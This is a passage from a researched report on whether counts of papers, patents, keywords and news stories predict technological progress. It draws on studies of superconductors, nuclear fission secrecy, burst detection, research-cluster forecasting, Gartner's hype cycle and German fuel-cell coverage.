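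New technologies are also the hardest to cover. Singh and colleagues applied the method to 1,757 technologies, which contain 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. They left out more than 11,000 groups with fewer than 100 patents each, and say that some of these may contain important emerging technologies. A regulator looking for early warning would probably care most about groups like these.

In their survey of 1,757 technologies, the number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. For example, the fifth-largest technology, network management software, had 64,666 patents and an estimated improvement rate of 229% a year, while the sixth-largest, a group of enzyme-based methods in biology, had 59,221 patents and an estimated rate of 5.6%.

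The improvement rates in this comparison are estimated from patents rather than measured, and the adjustment for centrality removes most of the effect of size in advance. Singh and colleagues argue that an effect of size could still show up because their technologies differ enough from the patent office's own classes. The very high rates estimated for software are also far outside the data used to fit the equation, in which the highest observed rate was 65%. These estimates are hard to check because reliable performance histories for software are rare.

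### More research for the same progress

Even if volume tracked effort perfectly, more effort might not produce faster progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied this by splitting progress into two parts:

rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. This rate held from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it, estimated as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, grew to more than 18 times its original size. Each researcher was therefore contributing about one-eighteenth as much by the end of that period, so research productivity in chips fell by nearly 7% a year,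 halving about once a decade.

Research on chips grew enormously without a great acceleration in progress, though an analyst who watched only the volume of research might have forecast one. Progress would probably have slowed without the extra researchers, so the growth in effort may have kept the trend going. In a mature technology, a rise in papers or patents may be a sign that the same progress is taking more work, and a fall could be a more useful warning than a rise.

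Whether chip researchers have become more productive depends on how one defines constant progress. Bloom and colleagues treat a steady percentage increase as a steady flow of ideas, but going from one billion transistors to two billion adds far more transistors than going from 1,000 to 2,000. On an absolute measure, researchers have become more productive. The choice makes little difference to a forecaster, because either way the growth in research did not signal a change in the trend.

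Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give another reason to distrust paper counts as a measure of progress. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects with many new papers each year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed little from year to year. A new paper in a large field was less likely to become highly cited or to turn attention away from earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers overwhelmed by new papers fall back on well-known ones, so new ideas have trouble getting noticed.

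They measure progress by turnover in what scientists cite, which is not the same as capability. A field can settle on a standard method and still get much better results from it, as the chip industry did for decades. But the finding fits Benson and Magee's result that technologies improve faster when their inventors build on recent work. A large field in which everyone cites the same old papers may have high paper counts but progress slowly.

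### Superconductors: papers after the discovery

The surge in papers on high-temperature superconductivity is obvious but easy to misread. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, measured in kelvin above absolute zero. A higher limit is better because cooling is expensive. Grace (2020), of the research group AI Impacts, traces the highest known limit from 1911, when scientists found that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvin. The record rose gradually for 75 years. After 1957, physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

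In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, reported a material that superconducted at temperatures up to around 30 kelvin. That was not far above the trend, but the material was surprising because it was a ceramic, and few physicists were looking for superconductors among ceramics. In 1987 a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

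Papers on superconducting ceramics surged only after high-temperature superconductivity was discovered in 1986. Laboratories around the world began studying the new materials within months, and in March 1987 physicists packed a New York meeting that ran through the night to hear dozens of short reports on them. A forecaster counting papers in 1985 would have had no reason to expect the discovery.

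It is harder to say whether the surge led the later records. Researchers who had read the first paper discovered the 90-kelvin material only months after it was published, so that one paper mattered more to the discovery than the number of papers did. In yearly data, the growth in papers and the rise in the record would appear almost together, and we couldn't tell which came first.

The surge was a poor guide to what came next. Physicists went on publishing thousands of papers a year on these materials, but by 1993 the record at ordinary pressure had reached only about 133 kelvin. People who took the excitement of 1987 as a sign that superconductors would soon work at room temperature were wrong. Still, the attention was a reasonable response to a real advance, and some of the research went into explaining the materials and making usable wires from them, which the temperature record does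 not measure.

For superconductors, the patent-based method estimated an improvement rate of 0.113 a year, fairly close to the observed rate of 0.095. But superconductors fit a smooth exponential curve worst of the 30 performance histories that Triulzi and Magee published. An average rate over 25 years does not show the jump in the middle, which a forecaster would have wanted to know about.

### Nuclear fission: the papers that stopped

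For nuclear fission, a drop in the number of papers was the warning sign. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons. Physicists quickly saw that each split might release more neutrons and set off a chain reaction, and they published nearly 100 papers on fission by the end of that year.

Some physicists, led by Leo Szilard, tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission results secret from Germany. Their first attempt failed, partly because a French group kept publishing. In 1940 American scientists set up a committee to review uranium papers before journals printed them, and authors agreed to hold back results that might help make a bomb. Papers on fission largely disappeared from American journals while research on it grew.

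In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium also splits spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library for responses to the discovery and found almost nothing on fission. He concluded that the Americans had classified the subject and were working hard on it, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right about the Americans, who ran the first reactor in Chicago that December and tested a bomb in July 1945.

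By Grace's figures, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, then to around 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. On a chart of fission papers, the subject would appear to have gone out of fashion in the years just before this jump, the largest in the history of explosives.

This case alone does not show that silence is a good leading indicator. Most subjects that vanish from journals do so because researchers lost interest or ran out of money. In 1942 the war could also have explained the silence, because it had moved many physicists to radar and other work. Flyorov could rule this out better than most because he knew the subject, that the results were exciting and who should have been publishing. Someone with only the yearly paper totals could not have done so. Soviet spies had also been reporting on British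 bomb research since 1941, so it is hard to say how much his letter contributed to the government's decision to start a programme.

Paper counts can measure effort only while researchers are free to publish and want to. When a government or a company has reason to hide its work, as some AI developers now do for commercial reasons, the number of papers can fall as progress speeds up, and nobody could tell from the count alone that the relation had reversed.

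### What tends to come before a major advance

Superconductors and fission are famous cases, so they may not be typical. At AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues examined a wider set of 37 technological trends for sudden jumps and found ten events that each contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the 90-kelvin superconductor.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, drew on this work and found that lesser-known but notable advances usually come before major ones, often after a long period of stagnation. Before the laser in 1960, for example, there were powerful electrical lamps in the 1930s and the argon flash, an explosively driven light source, in the 1940s. Two other methods of extracting nitrogen from the air came shortly before the Haber process, which made cheap fertilizer possible.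 One of them was more than twice as good as what came before it.

These early signs are changes in capability rather than attention. Someone tracking the brightest available light would have seen progress speed up in the decades before the laser, but a count of headlines might have missed the earlier advances because they were little known. Grace gives ballistic missiles as another example where performance data would have helped. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the Atlantic at all, and rockets were improving faster than aircraft. An observer following both trends could plausibly have predicted that the speed of delivering weapons across the ocean would jump once rockets had enough range, as it did in the late 1950s.

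Korzekwa also found that experts usually disagree about what will work until the advance happens. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Manhattan Project scientists made widely different predictions of the first bomb's power, and some expected it to fail entirely. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin largely caused a ten-year delay in its development. If AI fits the pattern, Korzekwa writes, researchers will probably argue about whether a major capability is feasible until someone demonstrates it. But he thinks AI is unlikely to follow the typical course of past technologies.

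If experts usually disagree until the end, there is a limit to what we can learn from either reading papers or counting them. A large literature can come from a community that agrees on how to proceed or from one that is stuck, and only a few of the papers may be about the approach that succeeds. Expert disagreement is also a weak predictor of success, because experts disagree about many ideas that never work.

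Korzekwa cautions that he did not check the patterns rigorously and that his explanations for them are largely speculative. He chose the technologies mostly from a list of suspected sudden jumps, strongly preferring those with clear measures of performance, so they were not a fair sample of all technologies, and he had no set of failures for comparison. He also thinks it plausible that the pattern of earlier, lesser-known advances has a boring explanation. Technology as a whole was accelerating for most of the period from 1700 to 2000, so almost any major advance in those years would have followed unusually rapid progress. He puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%.

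## Can keywords and research clusters warn earlier than raw counts?

A count of all the papers on a technology can hide a promising idea until enough papers cover it to change the total. Patent citation patterns tracked the pace of improvement much better than patent counts did, so analysts have looked for similar detail in scientific papers. Some follow individual words, and others follow research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another heavily. However, most tests of these methods examine only whether early signs in papers predict later growth in the number of papers.

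### How burst detection works

The simplest way to track a keyword is to count it every year and flag large rises. This produces many false alarms, because a word may appear in five titles one year and none the next. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduces an algorithm that ignores most short-lived jumps. It assumes that a word is used at either a normal or an elevated rate, and looks for the sequence of rates that best explains the counts, with a penalty for each move from normal to elevated. A rise is a burst only if the elevated rate improves the explanation by more than this penalty.

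For conference papers, which arrive in batches, let p₀ be the share of all titles that contain the word over the whole period, and let p₁ be a higher share. Kleinberg used double the normal share. If r of the d titles at one conference contain the word, the elevated setting explains that conference better than the normal one by:

gain = r × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + (d − r) × ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

The gain is negative when the word is rare. The penalty for moving the switch up is ln(n), where n is the number of conferences, and there is no penalty for moving it down.

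In an invented example, ten conferences have 50 papers each, and a word appears in 20 of the 500 titles. The normal share is then 4%, the elevated share is 8%, and the penalty for switching from normal to elevated is ln(10), or 2.30.

| Conference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles with the word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
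| Gain | −2.13 | −1.39 | −2.13 | −1.39 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 1.55 | 0.81 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

The gains from the fifth to the eighth conference add up to 3.26, which is more than 2.30, so the algorithm finds one burst over that period. The seventh conference alone would not have been enough, even with five titles.

Bursts look much more reliable in a finished record than they do as the data arrive, because an analyst who wants early warning doesn't have all ten conferences. After the fifth, the normal share would be only 2.4%, and the same calculation would narrowly find a burst, with a gain of 1.63 against a penalty of 1.61. If the word then appeared in only one title at the sixth conference, a recalculation would erase the burst.

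Kleinberg ranked the bursts of every word in the titles of papers from two database conferences from 1975 to 2001, and did the same for two conferences on the theory of computing. Almost all the top words had technical content. Bursts still under way in 2001 included "mining" (which began in 1995), "web" (1998) and "xml" (1999) at the database conferences, and "quantum" (1996) at the theory conferences. Other bursts reflected only a change in wording. "Data" and "base" scored highly in the 1970s because many authors still wrote "database" as two words, and "how" had a burst in the 1980s because titles beginning "How to" were in fashion.

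The technical bursts mostly came after the advance that prompted them. The web had been open to the public for years by 1998, and the XML standard for exchanging data came out a year before its burst. The "quantum" burst came in 1996, two years after Peter Shor presented his quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, but two years before researchers demonstrated the first very small quantum computers.

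Newer methods that rank words by how fast their use is accelerating have similar trouble with ordinary words. When *The long COVID research literature* applied one to papers from 2022, the top emerging term was "diseases". Such a term is easy to discard, but someone who knows the subject has to read the list.

### When the label and the work don't match

Word counts also depend on authors using the right name for their work. Nelson, Earle and colleagues (2012), in *Obliteration, Symbolic Adoption, and Other Finicky Challenges in Tracking Innovation Diffusion*, describe four reasons why they might not. Three of these make counts too low. The subject may not have a name yet, authors may avoid a name that has a bad reputation, or a method may become so familiar that nobody bothers to name it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Authors may also attach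 a fashionable name to work that doesn't deserve it, which makes counts too high.

Nelson and colleagues measured these errors for green chemistry, the design of chemicals and processes that prevent pollution. The field has twelve principles that a chemist can readily recognize in a paper, even if the paper never uses the term "green chemistry". The researchers searched for articles from 1990 to 2008 that contained the phrase, and for articles that a database had indexed under it. Two chemists also sorted 10,231 possibly relevant articles by hand.

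| Method | Articles found | Year of first article | Companies' share of organizations in the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the phrase | 5,799 | 1995 | 2% |
| Database index term | 5,592 | 1999 | 10% |
| Chemists' judgement | 4,763 | 1990 | 32% |

A search for the phrase "green chemistry" would have dated the start of the field five years too late and missed most of the early work by companies. For example, the chemical company Union Carbide first appears in 1991 in the chemists' list and in 2003 in the two lists based on labels. Up to 2000, the chemists found more articles each year than a search for either label did. From 2001, the label searches found more, which suggests that authors and indexers had begun to overuse the term. The labelled count therefore rose faster than the work. Even in the latest years, the chemists judged that about a quarter of the labelled articles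 were not green chemistry, and the label searches missed about a tenth of the articles that were.

The errors were worst in the first decade, when a warning would have been most useful. This is only one field, with unusually clear criteria. Labels such as "AI" have vaguer boundaries, so counts based on them may be even less accurate.

In the 1980s, many AI researchers who trained networks of simple artificial neurons called their approach connectionism. From about 2006, some of them began to use "deep learning" for networks with many layers, and the new name took over. Charts of the two terms would look as if one approach had died out and a new one had appeared, even though the main training method, backpropagation, had been widely known since 1986. Developers use backpropagation to train nearly all large AI models, but it is now so standard that few abstracts name it. A count of the word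 would therefore badly understate its importance.

### Looking for a topic before it has a name

If new topics are named late, an analyst could look for changes among topics that already have names. In *How are topics born?*, Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2017) tested whether existing topics draw closer together before a new one emerges from them. They built a network for each year from three million computer science papers, linking two topics whenever a paper covered both. They picked 75 topics whose names first appeared between 2000 and 2010, and 100 established topics for comparison.

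For each new topic, the researchers took the 20, 40 or 60 most closely related topics and looked at the five years before the new topic's name appeared. They found every set of three topics in this group that were all linked to one another, calculated how likely a paper on one of the three was to cover another, and fitted a straight line to see whether this overlap was rising. It rose faster around the new topics than around the established ones, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Before "cloud computing" appeared in 2006, for example, the overlap rose fastest among grid computing, distributed computer systems and web services.

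The result supports the idea that topics have a detectable early stage, but it does not show that anyone could have forecast them. Salatino and colleagues chose the related topics by which ones shared papers with the new topic after it was named, so an analyst in 2005 could not have known where in the network to look. The study also compares averages for two groups, so it gives no rate of correct forecasts or false alarms. The signal was weak for some topics, such as sentiment analysis (using software to judge whether a text is positive or negative), where the overlap measure rose at a rate of 0.349, against 0.273 for established topics in the same year.

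*Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics* (Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) looked instead at how authors describe a topic, using 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience. Software sorted the abstracts in each field into 500 topics. A second program, trained on abstracts whose authors had marked the sections, labelled each sentence as background, objective, data, design, method, result or conclusion. The researchers could then see, for example, whether stem cells appeared mainly as a tool or as a finding.

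Topics that appeared mostly as methods or data tended to grow, while those that appeared mostly as results tended to decline. A possible reason is that a method still has new uses ahead of it, while a topic producing many results is near its peak. Using only the first five years, the model predicted whether a topic would grow or decline with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the more common outcome.

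A forecaster would probably do worse than the model's 72.1%, because Prabhakaran and colleagues tested it only on topics that clearly rose or fell over the twenty years. In physical chemistry, 329 of the 500 topics did neither and only 44 grew, and a forecaster in 1995 could not have known which ones to leave out. The software also defined the topics using abstracts from all twenty years, including those published after 1995.

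Methods that rely on writing style also face a newer problem because the style of papers has changed since chatbots became common. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) found that the rhetoric of machine learning papers weakened slightly from 2018 to 2022 and became sharply stronger after 2023. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found changes in the wording of abstracts that changes in topic don't explain. A model trained on abstracts from the 1990s may therefore make errors on current ones.

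### Forecasting which research communities will grow

The largest test drew on a US intelligence programme. From 2011 to 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE to reduce technical surprise by scanning papers and patents. Its managers needed a standard of accuracy that users would understand, and borrowed one from forecasts of severe storms three days ahead:

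critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose that 100 storms occur and a forecaster predicts 150, 50 of them correctly. That gives 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so the index is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. This is roughly the best that storm forecasters can do, and FUSE adopted it as its benchmark.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick applied the benchmark to all of science in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020). Murdick had been the founding manager of FUSE. The researchers used citations to group some 40 million papers into about 100,000 research communities, each focused on a specific problem. A community showed exceptional growth if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year, measured from its earlier peak to three years after the forecast.

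Their forecast combines four measures:

- how recently the community reached its highest share of papers
- how recent its papers are
- whether its authors have begun to cite newer work than they used to
- how many of its papers appear in 250 leading journals

The number of papers added almost nothing once the model included these four. Momentum mattered much more. Of the communities with at least 20 papers that were at their highest share in 2013, about 18% went on to grow exceptionally. Among those whose peak was more than five years old, only 4 in 13,150 did.

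Forecasts made from data up to 2014 met the benchmark in six of nine broad fields. In computing, 172 of 3,261 research communities (about 5%) grew exceptionally. The method flagged about 258 communities, of which about 111 (43%) grew exceptionally, eight times the rate expected from picking at random. It missed about 61 others that did. The method did worst in the field that includes law, economics and political science, where only a fifth of the communities it flagged grew exceptionally.

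These figures are slightly generous. Klavans and colleagues set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, a number that a live forecaster would have to estimate. They also chose the weights for the four measures using outcomes from the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, though this probably made little difference because they fitted only four weights to more than 160,000 cases. More seriously, accuracy fell below the benchmark for forecasts dated 2010 to 2012, and the researchers could not say why.

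Even an accurate forecast of this kind flags many clusters. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* applied the method to 55,975 clusters and flagged 3% to 4%, or roughly 2,000. A funding agency could use such a list to decide what to read about, but a regulator could not act on it directly.

A simpler tool uses only the shape of a technology's publication curve. *Detecting technological maturity from bibliometric patterns*, a 2022 paper by Cauthen, Rai and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a neural network trained on the yearly paper counts of 22 technologies to tell whether a technology is just emerging or already growing. In a very small test on six other technologies, it was right 84.6% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58.3% to 100%. Adding artificial curves to the training data raised the average to 90.4%. The method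 is easy to run on thousands of technologies because it needs no expert to label the training examples, but this also means that no expert confirms that a technology with a mature-looking curve works any better than before.

### Do the forecasts predict progress or only papers?

All four studies predict something about the literature. Salatino and colleagues look for new names, Prabhakaran and colleagues and Klavans and colleagues predict popularity, and Cauthen and colleagues classify a curve of paper counts. None compares its forecasts with a measure of performance such as speed, cost or a test score. Researchers have also trained language models that forecast the popularity of medical research topics better than projecting past popularity forward does, but these models still predict the number of papers.

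Eight of the ten strongest computing forecasts that Klavans and colleagues published from 2014 came true, including the internet of things and software-defined networks, where programs rather than separate devices control the traffic. None of the ten was about neural networks, although these had sharply improved image recognition since 2012. One reason may be that the researchers had fixed their list of research communities using papers up to 2012 and assigned later papers to those communities, so no new one could form.

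Their ten strongest forecasts from 2018 were all in or close to AI, which was clearly the right area to watch. It was too early to score these forecasts when the paper came out in 2020. In hindsight, the list was a mixed guide to capability. It included few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples), which became a well-known ability of language models by 2020. It also included two techniques that others later displaced at the frontier. Image generators moved from generative adversarial networks to diffusion models, and language systems moved from standalone word embeddings (which represent words as lists of numbers) to transformers. Transformers date from 2017 but were not on the list. A reader would have learned that AI research was booming, but not which approach would produce the biggest gains.

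Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, come much closer to testing a real outcome. They asked whether clusters of medical papers could predict which research would lead to a new drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Approval requires trials showing that the drug is safe and works, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a capability change. They rebuilt the clusters for the end of each year since 1980, using only the citations available at that point. They then took the clusters containing the main trials for 99 drugs, most of them approved between 2012 and 2017, and traced them back through earlier years.

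The model gave a positive signal before approval for about 80% of the drugs, and at least eight years before for about 65%. For the 29 drugs where the start date of an important mid-stage trial could be found, the signal came before the trial in 86% of cases. Rapid recent growth in papers was one of the strongest predictors. Clusters that led to drugs also had more reviews and commentary, and a larger share of clinical papers, than others. Other clusters of similar size on the same disease in the same year scored much lower, so the model was doing more than picking out heavily researched diseases.

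Starting from approved drugs leaves out failures. To partly correct for this, Arabi and Hutchins also examined 21 drugs that looked promising but failed in late trials. Thirteen of them had received a positive signal, compared with 81 of the 99 approved drugs. The signal was common in both groups, though more so among approved drugs, and 21 failures are too few to measure the difference well. One of the failures was the cancer drug iniparib, but other drugs in its class later succeeded. The researchers conclude that the model identifies promising lines of research rather than particular drugs.

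False alarms would also make up a far larger share of warnings in practice than in the researchers' main test, where half of the clusters had led to a drug. The model's score on that test is consistent with flagging 84% of the clusters that led to a drug and 16% of the others. Suppose that only 10 clusters in 1,000 lead to a drug. The model would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 158 of the other 990, so only about 5% of its warnings would be right. The true share could be higher, because the researchers' data cover only a minority of approved drugs and some apparent false alarms may be successes missing from the data. For their forecasts from 2025 data, they required a high score three years in a row and listed 43 clusters.

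A long warning is also easier to get in medicine than in AI, because a drug goes through years of trials after the research that inspired it, and papers have time to accumulate before the outcome. An AI developer can turn a new idea into a released model within months, before other researchers have written enough papers to form a cluster.

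## Does press coverage come before or after an advance?

Järvenpää and colleagues found that newspapers covered blue LEDs ten years before Shuji Nakamura's invention, but covered laser cladding only about 25 years after engineering publications did. Even allowing for gaps in old news archives, these cases differ too much for press coverage to have one typical lead or lag. Much of the difference probably comes from what prompts journalists to write about a technology.

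### What makes a technology news

In the simplest case, someone demonstrates a machine doing something new, and stories appear within days. This coverage lags the capability change because the machine has to work before anyone can show it, but the lag is usually short. The stories may still come years before the technology is cheap or reliable enough for ordinary use.

Press coverage of a product can come before or after the advance. When a company puts a product on sale, the coverage trails the laboratory work by the time the engineering took. Coverage of a planned product comes first, and the product may be late or never arrive. Around 2000, for example, Daimler and then other carmakers said confidently that they would sell hydrogen cars in 2004, but ordinary drivers were still waiting for them long after that.

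*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) suggests that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure. It compares hybrid cars, which run on ordinary petrol, with fuel-cell cars, which need hydrogen filling stations. Nobody will build the stations without believing that the cars are coming. If this is right, some of the heaviest early coverage may go to the technologies that are furthest from being ready.

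Stories about investment come after whatever persuaded the investors and before any results the money pays for. Coverage driven by fear is the least connected to progress, because an accident or a warning from experts can multiply the number of stories without any change in what the technology can do.

A yearly count of news stories includes coverage of both demonstrations and announcements. If demonstrations dominate one year and announcements the next, the count could change from a lagging signal to a leading one, and the total would not show the change.

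### The hype cycle as a claim about timing

The best-known account of how attention relates to progress is the hype cycle, a chart the research firm Gartner has published every year since 1995. Gartner (2025) describes a sequence that begins with a "technology trigger", typically a well-publicized innovation. Expectations climb to an unrealistic peak, then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment". The technology then improves gradually until people understand it and put it to good use.

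Gartner sells companies advice about when to adopt new technologies. Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) presents the firm's hype cycle charts as a way to cover a technology's early years, which the usual performance and adoption curves show little about.

The cycle predicts that attention should peak well before a technology becomes useful, and that a technology that falls out of favour should later recover. An investor who believes the first prediction would wait after a burst of headlines, and one who believes both would buy while the technology was out of favour.

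Gartner's curve shows expectations, or "visibility", which its writers have not always defined, so neither prediction is about capability in the sense used here. A technology can get steadily better while its reputation rises and falls. In June 2024 Gartner judged that generative AI had passed its peak of expectations, as 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reports, but the models kept improving quickly.

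### How often does the cycle occur?

One way to test the hype cycle is to check whether counts of news stories follow its curve. Järvenpää and Mäkinen (2008), in *Empirically detecting the hype cycle with the life cycle indicators*, explored this for three technologies, using the kind of publication counts that Watts and Porter proposed. Three cases can show that the pattern is possible, but not how common it is. Separate bibliometric work on DVDs found that their media visibility broadly followed Gartner's curve. But DVDs were a commercial success, so their case is not evidence about technologies that never recovered after the hype faded.

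In a Finnish master's thesis, *Hypesyklin tunnistaminen tietyistä jätteenkäsittelyteknologioista*, Rantanen (2016) looked for the hype cycle in news about waste-treatment technologies. Coverage strongly resembled the hype curve for two technologies in the United States and two different ones in Germany. The same technologies were available in both countries, so the shape must depend partly on local politics or the local press. Searches for Brazil found too few articles to show any trend, possibly because of the news database's sources.

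Other researchers have looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies between the model and Gartner's reports. This is a fair test of whether Gartner applies its model consistently, but a weaker test of whether hype cycles exist, because the data are Gartner's opinions.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts. Some technologies on the 1995 chart, such as object-oriented programming, became so common that people now take them for granted. Emergent computing disappeared from view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. Mullany concluded that an alarming number of trends were "flashes in the pan". A weakness of his method is that it tracks technologies by name. Gartner may drop a name from the chart because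 the technology has failed, no longer counts as emerging, or is now called something else, and an outsider has to judge which.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work by combining decades of Gartner's placements with the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go all the way from excitement to disappointment to widespread use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. Together, these estimates imply that only about half of the technologies enter a trough. Cloud computing and solar power, for example, grew without a bust, while home 3D printing and carbon nanotubes had a boom and a bust but no real comeback.

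These figures are rough. The Economist gives no sample size and quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania calling the underlying information "vibe-based data". Some technologies now in the trough may recover later, which would make six in ten too high. Gartner also picks technologies that are already getting attention, so the count probably misses many that succeeded without much attention.

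Still, the estimate gives forecasters a base rate that the chart leaves out, the share of all tracked technologies that recover. If only about 40% recover from the trough, an investor who expects every technology to recover after attention collapses will usually be wrong.

### Fuel cells: headlines before performance

A fuel cell generates electricity from hydrogen or natural gas by a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. In the late 1990s, companies hoped to put small ones in the basements of houses to supply heat and power. Ruef and Markard (2005) counted articles about fuel cells in national German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004 and read them for expectations about stationary fuel cells, the kind used in buildings.

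Press coverage of fuel cells was sparse in the early 1990s, rose sharply from 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. At the peak, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung ran 120 articles on fuel cells in a year, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997.

Expectations changed along with the number of articles. Until 1998 the few articles were optimistic but vague. Between 1999 and 2001 they described commercial success as imminent, especially for home heating. Some manufacturers missed their own target of a 2001 launch, but newspapers did not hold this against them and continued to predict success soon. In May 2001 one newspaper quoted a forecast that the technology would compete on price within three to four years. From 2002 the predictions became cautious, and few people expected a launch before 2010.

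The units were far from ready when coverage peaked. Two years later, a newspaper reported that they lasted about two years, compared with twenty for conventional heating equipment, and cost €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt of electrical power to make. The head of Vaillant, a heating manufacturer, said that they would be competitive only at around €1,000 per installed kilowatt, and that the company did not know when it would reach that cost. Costs therefore had to fall by a factor of roughly 20 to 50.

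The coverage came before the performance it described, but it did not help predict when that performance would arrive. The 2001 peak was misleading as a sign that home fuel cells would be competitive by 2005. With no time limit, it could count as an early signal, but so could early coverage of almost any technology that eventually works.

The cycle also predicts a recovery, which is harder to judge from newspapers because research never collapsed as coverage did. Ruef and Markard use the number of fuel-cell conference days as a rough sign of innovation activity. That number peaked in 2002, a year after press coverage did, then fell only moderately and settled at a high level. Some of the one-year delay came from planning, since a conference can take one or two years to organize.

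Patents also suggest that work on fuel cells continued after press coverage fell. *Renewed faith in fuel cells*, from the Society of Chemical Industry (SCI), gives 4,940 patent applications for 2001 to 2010, nearly twice as many as in the previous decade. Patenting in general was growing too, so not all of the increase reflects special interest in fuel cells. Leon (2011), writing for the Clean Energy Group, a US non-profit, describes slow but steady progress after press attention faded. Not every company survived, and the Swiss pioneer Sulzer Hexis was laying off its staff by late 2005. But a forecaster would have been wrong to treat the fall in coverage as the end of the field.

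### Can coverage cause progress?

If coverage draws in money and talented people, it could lead progress even if every story at the time was wrong.

The fuel-cell case gives some evidence that press coverage leads to more development work. Before about 2000, Sulzer Hexis and Vaillant were the only European heating manufacturers developing fuel-cell heaters. Several others joined around the time coverage was rising fastest. After 2002, governments and companies set up so many programmes that nearly every German state had its own funding scheme for hydrogen and fuel cells.

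Ruef and Markard describe a loop in which rising expectations prompted more conferences and probably more projects, which gave newspapers more to write about. The loop ended when the products failed to appear, but research that began during the hype continued after it because a government programme can take a year or more to prepare and then runs for a fixed term.

In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde (2012) reach a similar conclusion about hydrogen more broadly, arguing that the hype set off a race to innovate as well as a contest of promises. The disappointment did most damage where nobody had turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) also found that some organizations were much more sensitive than others to changes in expectations.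 An investor can leave within weeks, while a public laboratory with a five-year grant has little reason to.

Older examples involve far more money. The Economist points to the British railway mania of the nineteenth century, when railway companies raised capital in a stock market bubble and used it to build track after the crash. In the 1990s, telecoms firms invested billions in fibre-optic cables that later carried the internet, although 135 big dotcom companies failed in the crash of 2000. In both cases investors' enthusiasm funded infrastructure, but most of the effect was on adoption, because trains and optical fibre already worked. It is also not clear how much of that enthusiasm came from newspapers.

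There is also reason to be cautious about the fuel-cell evidence, because Ruef and Markard only presume that the hype prompted the new projects. The same announcements by manufacturers could have caused both the headlines and the investment, in which case the headlines would have made little difference. Nobody compared fuel cells with a similar technology that received no publicity. Some experts also worried that enthusiasm for fuel cells was diverting resources from other ways of producing heat and power together that were about as efficient. If so, publicity could have sped up fuel cells by slowing down those alternatives.

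There is less evidence for the second step, that effort leads to better performance. Venture capitalists and governments put money into fuel cells around 2000, but the technical problems were harder than expected, and many early installations were unreliable or too expensive. Leon's account suggests that the money led to some progress, though much less than readers of the headlines would have expected.

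When press coverage does attract funding that leads to technical progress, the effect will be difficult to see in the data. If coverage peaks in year one, funding arrives in year three and better devices appear in year eight, progress will speed up while coverage is low. An analyst who compared coverage and progress year by year might find a negative correlation and conclude that coverage did not help. The two series would line up only if the analyst shifted one by seven years, and few technologies have records long enough to test a shift of that length.

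### Wind and solar: headlines before output

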